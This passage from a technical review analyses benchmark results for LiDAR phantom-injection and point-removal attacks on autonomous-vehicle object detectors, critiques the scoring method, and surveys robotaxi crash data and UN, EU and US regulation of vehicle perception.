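Five of the nine detectors use a single scan: CenterPoint, CenterFormer, DSVT, PHiM (which processes the scan sector by sector as the sensor turns) and LoGoNet (which adds camera images). The other four also use earlier scans. *MSF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes boxes in the current scan, traces each one back through earlier scans using its estimated speed, and refines the box with the points it finds there. PTT stores only the boxes from earlier scans, not their points. In the benchmark, both start from boxes that CenterPoint-4f proposes.

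The table gives success rates for the densest phantoms fixed to the road and for two removal attacks.

| Detector | Scans | Clean mAP | Phantoms accepted | Vehicles lost, 20° sector | Vehicles lost, 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 99% | 74% |
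| LoGoNet (with cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues ranked the detectors by resistance to injection and by resistance to removal, and found that the two rankings were nearly opposite (R² = 0.87). They conclude that detectors with better scores on clean data withstand removal better but are more vulnerable to injection.

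Attack success rates follow the number of scans a detector uses more closely than its clean accuracy. DSVT scores almost as high as PTT on clean data, but attacks on it succeed about as often as attacks on the other single-scan detectors. CenterPoint-4f has lower clean accuracy than CenterFormer, yet its results on both attacks are similar to those of the other multi-scan detectors. The most direct comparison is between the two versions of CenterPoint, where going from one scan to four raised the share of accepted phantoms from 32% to 45% and lowered the share of lost vehicles from 77% to 59%.

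Merging scans could plausibly cause both effects. A stationary phantom adds points in the same place in all four scans, which makes it look more solid. A parked car that keeps a tenth of its points in each scan has four times that many after merging.

The share of points that survive matters more than the width of the removal sector. A car that normally returns 500 points keeps about 50 under the 60° attack, 5 under the 30° attack and none under the 20° attack, which defeats nearly every detector. Wider attacks remove a smaller share of points because the laser has to fire for longer and overheats. At 10°, the success rate falls to between 68% and 90%, probably because the sector often doesn't cover the whole vehicle.

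Camera images did not protect LoGoNet from phantoms. LoGoNet uses the images to enrich the LiDAR features but does not check whether the two sensors agree, so a strong LiDAR signal alone can produce a detection. Three other fusion detectors resisted most of Hallyburton and colleagues' phantoms, but those phantoms had at most 200 points. How well a camera protects a detector therefore depends on the fusion method and probably on the phantom's density.

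A developer choosing between the two weaknesses might prefer a multi-scan detector. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* notes that researchers regard hiding a real object as more dangerous than adding a false one, because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision. Cameras can also help reject a phantom after detection, but if a real car leaves no points and no box, another sensor has to find it.

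### What the overlap rule does to the numbers

The IoU threshold of 0.7 is so strict that a box 0.8 m too far forward on a car fails it. The benchmark therefore undercounts phantoms, because it records a failed attack when a phantom's box is misplaced, although the vehicle would brake for that box too. It also overcounts disappearances, because it can count a real car that has lost most of its points as having disappeared when the detector still reports a car in nearly the right place.

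The 0.7 threshold could also produce part of the difference between the detectors. Suppose two detectors accept the same phantoms and find the same damaged cars, but one draws its boxes more precisely. More of its phantom boxes pass the threshold, which raises its injection rate, and more of its boxes around damaged cars pass too, which lowers its removal rate. Its scores would differ from the other detector's even though both behave the same on the road. Detectors that refine their boxes with earlier scans are likely to be the more precise ones. Scoring the same outputs at a lower threshold would show how much of the gap remains, but Zhang and colleagues report results only at 0.7.

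The rule also sets no minimum confidence. For most detectors, at least a fifth of the accepted phantoms have a confidence above 0.7, so raising the threshold would not remove them all. Vehicles still detected after a removal attack mostly have low confidence. Under the 60° attack, PTT's most common confidence for these vehicles is 0.59 lower than on clean data, so it is 0.41 at most. CenterPoint's falls by only 0.15. Some of PTT's advantage therefore comes from weak detections, which planning software would use with a cut-off of 0.15 but discard with a cut-off of 0.5.

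In their study of computed perturbations, Chandorkar and colleagues argue that the ASR is also inflated when it counts objects that the detector misses even without an attack. Their rate excludes every object missed on the clean scan, and it also counts an attack as successful if it pushes the confidence below 0.15. On Waymo data, this rate differed from the standard one by at most 0.02, which suggests that the inflation can be small. However, the effect depends on how strictly a study defines a miss, and the 0.7 rule is strict.

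Zhang and colleagues do not report how many target vehicles each detector misses without an attack. If that share is m, and an attack never reveals a car the detector had missed, the share of vehicles that the attack newly hides is

(ASR − m) ÷ (1 − m).

If m were 20% for both detectors, the correction would lower CenterPoint's rate from 77% to 71% and PTT's from 50% to 38%, widening the gap between them.

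The ASR also treats each scan separately. A detector with a rate of 45% might accept the same 45% of phantoms in every scan, in which case fewer than half of the attacks would make the vehicle brake. It might instead accept every phantom in 45% of the scans, and a tracker could then keep tracking all of them between detections. Position also matters, because if phantoms are spread evenly over 3 m to either side, about a third stand beside the path of a vehicle 2 m wide on a straight road.

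Small differences between detectors are not meaningful. Each copy contains about 585 separate attacks, and scans from the same attack resemble one another. If only the attacks count as independent, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about plus or minus four percentage points. The gap between MSF-8f and PTT could be chance, but the gap between the single-scan and multi-scan groups is too large to be.

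### Heavy reliance on the current scan

Zhang and colleagues suggest two causes for the vulnerability to phantoms. One is that multi-scan detectors trust the newest scan too much. They followed the success rate through the start and end of each attack to find out how much the history counts. For CenterPoint-4f and a 40° removal sector, it developed as follows:

| Current scan | Three earlier scans | Vehicles lost |
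|---|---|---|
| attacked | clean | about 47% |
| attacked | attacked | about 90% |
| clean | attacked | about 15% |

As soon as the current scan is clean again, the detector finds most vehicles, even though three of its four scans still lack them. PTT's rate then drops from about 85% to 10%, with 31 attacked scans still in its history. Some of the remaining misses may be vehicles that the detectors would have missed anyway. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detection depends mostly on the current scan and that the history mainly refines boxes. They note that these detectors usually bring in the history only after proposing objects.

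When the current scan is damaged, three clean scans in the history cut the losses from 90% to 47%. Relying on the current scan is partly sensible, because a car that was ahead a second ago may have driven off.

Reliance on the current scan can't explain the asymmetry either, because single-scan detectors rely on it entirely and accept the fewest phantoms. At most, it explains why a clean history doesn't protect multi-scan detectors better at the start of an attack.

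### Training with pasted cars

The other suggested cause is the training data. Many LiDAR detectors use ground-truth sampling, which copies labelled objects from some scans into others so that the network trains on more cars, pedestrians and cyclists. According to *Real3D-Aug* (2022), the method came with the detector SECOND. It removes a pasted object that collides with another but does not check whether the sensor could have seen it there. A network trained to report objects the sensor could not have seen might also report injected ones, because an attacker adds points in much the same way.

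*JDT3D* (2024), which trains a detector and tracker together, pastes the same object into consecutive scans because ordinary pasting would create objects that appear only sporadically in a sequence. This resembles a sustained injection attack even more closely than ordinary pasting does.

The resemblance is weaker in one respect, because pasted cars can violate occlusion, as Zhang and colleagues stress, while their own phantoms respect the line of sight. *Real3D-Aug* proposes physically consistent pasting, which would make the training cars look more like these phantoms and so might not help a detector reject them.

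To separate the two causes, Zhang and colleagues added a memory module called Latent Occupancy Tracking to PHiM. The module divides the area around the vehicle into cells by direction and distance and estimates which ones are occupied. It also forecasts occupancy from earlier data, averages the forecast with the observation, and deletes doubtful cells before the detector looks for objects. The team trained both versions of PHiM on a twentieth of the Waymo data and tested them on a fifth of the attacked data.

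The module lowered the success rate of removal attacks at every sector width, by 4.6 percentage points at 60° (from 86.8% to 82.3%) but by almost nothing at 20°. It raised the success rate of injection attacks in five of the six settings, and by 2.4 points on average across all six. The largest increase was from 24.4% to 30.2%, for phantoms of medium density fixed to the road. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors building up over time cannot be responsible, because the module filters each scan before detection. They see the result as evidence that training with pasted cars is to blame.

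This is weak support because they trained every version of PHiM with pasted cars, so the experiment varied the memory but not the suspected cause. The module also forecasts only from one sector to the next within a single scan, so the test provides little evidence about detectors that carry a phantom from one scan to another.

Two other explanations fit the result equally well. The module raised PHiM's clean mAP from 48.97 to 54.28, so it may have made the boxes more precise, which would produce the same pattern under the 0.7 rule. The module also learned from labelled boxes which cells to treat as occupied, so it may keep anything shaped like a vehicle, including a phantom.

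A direct test would train the same detector with and without pasted cars and run both versions on the attacked scans. In *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained PV-RCNN with and without pasting on KITTI's 64-beam scans, but tested it on scans thinned to 16 beams, with no phantoms. Pasting raised AP for cars from 54.07 to 57.61 but cut it for pedestrians from 27.13 to 14.45. They suspect that the network had memorised the shapes of the pasted objects. Pasting evidently changes what a detector accepts, and the direction depends on the class.

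If pasting turns out to be the cause, developers could drop it, but that would slow training and lower scores on clean data. They could instead paste some objects without labels so that the network learns to ignore them, though it might then also miss half-hidden real cars, as Sun and colleagues' retrained detectors did.

### From simulation to sensor

Zhang and colleagues describe tests with real spoofing hardware as important future work to confirm their ranking of detectors. The ranking could change because real phantoms are less steady than simulated ones. False points on the VLP-16 jumped around between scans, whereas the benchmark replays a rigid shape. Merging four scans of a jittering phantom would smear it, so multi-scan detectors might reject more phantoms in real tests than they do in the benchmark. On newer sensors, the 2023 laser tests could not produce shaped phantoms.

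Removal attacks on real sensors can leave scattered points behind, while the benchmark deletes points cleanly. The vehicle in a recorded drive also cannot react, so it stays on its original path towards a phantom object for which it would have braked two seconds earlier.

A later release, *ATLAS-nuScenes*, applies the same twelve attacks to nuScenes, and a companion set covers KITTI. Its creators are anonymous while their paper is under review. They lowered the overlap threshold from 0.7 to 0.3, so a box can lie 2.4 m too far forward on a 4.5 m car and still count. The lower threshold is much closer to what matters for braking. The attacks cover the last eight labelled scans of each scene, which gives 1,219 scans for each injection setting and 869 for each removal setting. The release contains the data and the scoring rule but no detector results, so it does not show whether the asymmetry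 still appears at the lower threshold.

*MirrorGuard* (November 2026) measures the effect on driving more directly, although for a different attack. Its defence removes the phantom points that a physical mirror creates in a vehicle's LiDAR scan. A tracker in the driving software Autoware kept the phantom on the vehicle's path in 41 of 85 scans without the defence and in one scan with it. In closed-loop drives, where the vehicle responds to what its software detects, the defence prevented every phantom stop and rear-end collision. Testing the nine detectors in such drives would show how many accepted phantoms lead to braking, which a success rate per scan cannot show.

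## Safety records and legal requirements

Simulated attacks show how detectors can fail, but not how often such failures hurt anyone. The best evidence from public roads comes from Waymo, whose LiDAR-equipped driverless cars crash far less often than human drivers on similar streets. These records contain little information about how well the cars' perception works in fog, in snow or under attack. Lawmakers have not set a standard test of perception and rely mostly on each manufacturer's own safety argument.

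### Crashes per mile

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published an independent comparison of driverless Waymo cars with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers 50 million driverless Waymo miles (80 million km) from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same four urban areas. Both totals exclude motorways. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

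The main difficulty in comparing robotaxis with human drivers was that their crashes are reported differently. Until 2025, federal rules made robotaxi companies report almost any contact, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records and removed duplicates, incidents on private land and cars under manual control, which left 736 crashes. They then read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. These judgements are subjective, but even with twice as many crashes, Waymo's rate would be 37% below the human one.

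Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, the two rates were about the same, based on only two crashes. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's mileage there gives an overall reduction of 67%, so the advantage does not come from driving more in safer cities.

Rear-end crashes give indirect evidence about perception, because a car should hit the vehicle ahead more often if it misses objects and get hit from behind more often if it brakes for objects that aren't there. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles hit them from behind 13 times, 40% below the human rate, although with so few crashes that difference could be chance. Neither failure was common enough to raise the rate of these crashes above the human level.

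Phantom detections can also injure people without causing a collision. According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, TechCrunch found dozens of injuries among Waymo and Zoox test drivers in US workplace safety data for 2025. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that did not exist. These injuries do not appear in crash statistics.

Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

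Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for those that drivers do not report, and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. In San Francisco, this benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27 for the wider urban area, which includes Oakland, or 1.87 after correcting for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Waymo's rate in the city is 90% lower than its own benchmark, but would be 64% lower than the corrected IIHS figure. Some weighting is fair because dense streets are more dangerous, but the size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on it.

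Critics also object to the human drivers chosen for comparison. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that comparing new, sensor-equipped cars with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that company dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases. Empty cars also lower the injury figures. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car.

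Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that the insurers' association NAMIC still lacks the data insurers want, which are credible figures on the frequency, severity, cause and repair cost of losses. The crash-rate results also apply only to Waymo. Cruise had 50 of the 159 crashes serious enough for a police report, but published too little about its mileage for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a crash rate.

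### Why the figures reveal little about fog, snow or attacks

Waymo states that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own data nor the human benchmark includes snow. In other bad weather, the company can stop driving. In May 2026, it suspended service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee over flooding concerns, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

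Such limits on the operational design domain are a sound safety measure because they keep robotaxis off flooded roads, but they also distort the comparison with human drivers. Many people keep driving during a storm, and their crashes count towards the benchmark while the robotaxis are parked. Waymo's figures for human mileage are annual averages, so the company cannot exclude those hours.

Thick fog is so rare that a system could have a severe weakness in it without noticeably changing Waymo's published rate of crashes with injuries. Such fog accounts for an estimated 0.01% of driving, which would be about 27,000 of Waymo's 271 million miles. Even if fog made a crash with injuries fifty times as likely, it would add only about one such crash to a total of roughly 180.

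Only two of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for wet roads because nobody publishes mileage by road condition.

Crash reports also seldom identify a sensor or detector as the cause. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the crash descriptions they read, and some were entirely redacted. The recall reports on the smoke and flood events name no sensor either. IIHS president David Harkey warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues recommend compulsory mileage reports by month and place, and stricter limits on redaction. Recording whether any sensor was degraded before the crash would also make the data useful for studying perception.

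Researchers carried out the known spoofing attacks on vehicle LiDARs. The IIHS study has no crash type for attacks, and neither recall report attributes its event to one. This is only weak evidence that nobody else has tried, because in a crash report a removal attack would look like an ordinary missed object and an injected phantom would look like unexplained braking. An investigator would need the raw LiDAR recording to recognise either.

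### Cameras alone in poor visibility

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), uses only cameras and requires constant driver supervision. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether the system recognises when its cameras can no longer see well and warns the driver in time. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system gave no warning until immediately before the impact, and it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

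Tesla began removing radar from its perception system in mid-2021. It started work on improving its detection of poor visibility in June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the improved detection might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, which can precede a recall, and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks Tesla how far away its system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", and why Tesla changed its degraded-vision warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. The investigation was still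 under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

Nine crashes are not enough to work out a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles the system drove in poor visibility. Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026) reports that Tesla told the US Senate that cars using the system travel 5.1 million miles between major collisions, compared with a US average of 699,000. That figure reflects the software and a supervising driver together, so it does not show how well the cameras work alone.

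The investigation is also weak evidence in favour of LiDAR, which should cope better with glare but loses range in fog and dust too. NHTSA is examining a system's failure to detect how much its perception has degraded, and the same failure can affect a LiDAR with a thin film of salt on its window.

### The UN and EU rules

UN Regulation 157 sets a minimum forward detection range for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without continuous input from the driver. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 (United Nations, *UN Regulation No 157*, 2021). It originally applied to motorways at up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The manufacturer must declare the forward detection range, which is the distance at which the system reliably recognises a target and can respond. The minimum is 46 m at 60 km/h and rises to 150 m at 130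 km/h.

A car needs 111 m to stop from 130 km/h on a dry road, so a range of 150 m leaves some margin, but with braking at 3.5 m/s² it needs 204 m. Because a system cannot always reach the minimum range, the regulation requires the manufacturer to plan for conditions that shorten it. In those conditions, the system can stay off, slow down or hand control back to the driver. Mud or ice on the sensor window also shortens the range, so the plans have to cover a blocked sensor.

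If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency stop, although it may stop sooner after a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the car travels 360 m in that time, more than twice the required detection range. If the LiDAR suddenly loses its forward view, the car therefore has to slow down while it waits for the driver.

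A draft UN regulation, numbered 185, covers vehicles that need no driver. It is not yet in force, although headlines described it as adopted after the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for it on 24 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It will become binding unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, by the end of January 2027. Countries that object will be exempt even if it becomes binding on others.

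The regulation, on the "approval of motor vehicles with regard to their Automated Driving Systems", covers cars, buses and lorries. It requires companies to have a safety management system and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A parallel text for countries outside that agreement also requires simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

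The new approach could replace the fixed detection ranges. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are approved under the new regulation. Manufacturers of exempt systems would have to justify the detection range in the safety case. This suits vehicles that drive in many different places, but it makes the quality of the assessor's review much more important.

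The EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, cover vehicles that operate in a defined area, travel between fixed points or park themselves. When the European Commission adopted the rules in 2022, it limited approvals to small series, which for cars means 1,500 of one type a year. Manufacturers must set their own acceptance criterion for risk, and the regulation gives an indicative value of one death per ten million hours of operation.

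No company can yet prove such a rate from road data alone. Doing so with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, and Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 17 million hours at an average of 25 km/h. A new manufacturer has to rely on simulation and tests of individual parts, so its safety case depends heavily on how realistic its simulated fog, snow and occlusion are.

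### US recalls and crash reporting

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government doesn't approve vehicles before sale. The standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, under this system. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 3 September 2026, the day commercial service began. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining whether Tesla certified the vehicle by treating some standards as inapplicable.

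The main federal tools for perception apply after something has gone wrong. Manufacturers must recall vehicles with a safety defect, even if the vehicles meet every standard. Companies must also report a crash if automation was active at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. A June 2025 amendment raised the damage threshold for reporting closer to the one for police reports, which removes many trivial incidents from the data. Companies still don't have to report mileage.

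These tools can work quickly, because a company can update a whole fleet's software within days. But they depend on an incident to reveal the weakness, so a detector that performs badly in freezing fog would attract no attention until a vehicle encountered those conditions. In February 2026, Congress was considering legislation to make it easier to deploy vehicles without human controls, according to Republic World, after years of disagreement over whether to legislate.

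### Faults, sensor limits and attacks

Different standards cover hazards with different causes. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a laser that stops firing. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, for example because a sensor cannot see through fog or a detector has never learned to recognise smoke. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard, and UN Regulation 155, which makes protection against cyberattacks a condition of vehicle approval.

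The table applies this division to a pedestrian whose points are missing from a scan.

| Cause of the missing points | Standard |
|---|---|
| A broken laser or receiver | ISO 26262 |
| Fog, or a van in front of the pedestrian | ISO 21448 |
| Pulses that happen to arrive from another car's LiDAR | ISO 21448 |
| Pulses that someone aims at the sensor | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 |
| A sheet of absorbing material placed by an attacker | unclear |

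Regulation 155 covers attacks through sensors, since its list of threats includes interference with them. Manufacturers must assess these threats, reduce the risks and monitor for new ones. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is, based on the time, expertise, equipment and opportunity an attacker would need. They can accept a risk they consider small enough.

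Removal attacks, which make a road look empty, show the weakness of this division. Fault checks do not detect them because the LiDAR is working and measures the light that reaches it. The ISO 21448 analysis can exclude them because they are deliberate. That leaves the security team to assess them, and in 2022 it could reasonably have rated the danger low because researchers had shown such attacks only on stationary or very slow vehicles. That rating would be hard to defend after the 2025 test at 60 km/h.

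The usual security measures, encryption and message authentication, don't help against false LiDAR signals. They protect data inside the vehicle, but the false information enters the sensor as light, before there are any data to protect. Software that slows the vehicle when part of a scan looks wrong is one defence that does help, but perception engineers are responsible for it, not the security team.

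Manufacturers should therefore analyse the loss of a sector once, whatever the cause, and give one team responsibility for the vehicle's response. The cause still matters for estimating how often the loss will happen. The joint analysis would also cover an absorbing sheet beside the road, which is neither a natural limit of the sensor nor a conventional cyberattack.

### Should the law require a benchmark score?

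None of these rules is known to require a minimum score on a corruption or spoofing benchmark. The closest equivalent is the detection range required by Regulation 157, which applies to the complete system as installed on its vehicle.

A common test would make safety cases easier to assess. Manufacturers select the evidence in their own safety cases, and an assessor who sees only one company's results cannot easily tell whether they are poor. Corrupted scans are easy to produce, and every developer could run the same ones before release. Without such a requirement, NHTSA had to write to Tesla for basic figures on detection in fog and smoke after nine crashes, nearly two years into its investigation.

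The existing benchmarks, however, are poorly suited to this purpose. They use recordings from particular sensors, and the ranking of networks can reverse when the sensor changes. Manufacturers could also train on the required corruptions and raise the score without improving performance in other conditions. In *ATLAS*, average precision barely changed while detectors accepted up to half of the phantoms, so a legal minimum based on that measure would not reveal the problem. A fixed spoofing test would also soon be outdated. Pulse fingerprinting, for example, looked strong against the attacks of 2023 and much weaker against those of 2025.

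A test of the complete vehicle would avoid most of these problems. The manufacturer would measure how far away the vehicle, with its production sensors, detects a pedestrian and a dark car in clear air, rain and fog of a stated visibility. It would then have to show that the vehicle limits its speed so that it can stop within those distances. If fog cuts the detection distance to 24 m, for example, the vehicle could drive no faster than about 55 km/h on a dry road and 41 km/h on a slippery one.

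The same test could cover attacks without imitating any particular device. An assessor would remove or scramble the LiDAR points in one sector while the vehicle drives on a closed track, and measure how long the vehicle takes to slow down. Publishing the distances and reaction times would let cities and insurers compare vehicles. The assessor could vary the sector and timing between tests so that manufacturers could not train for them.
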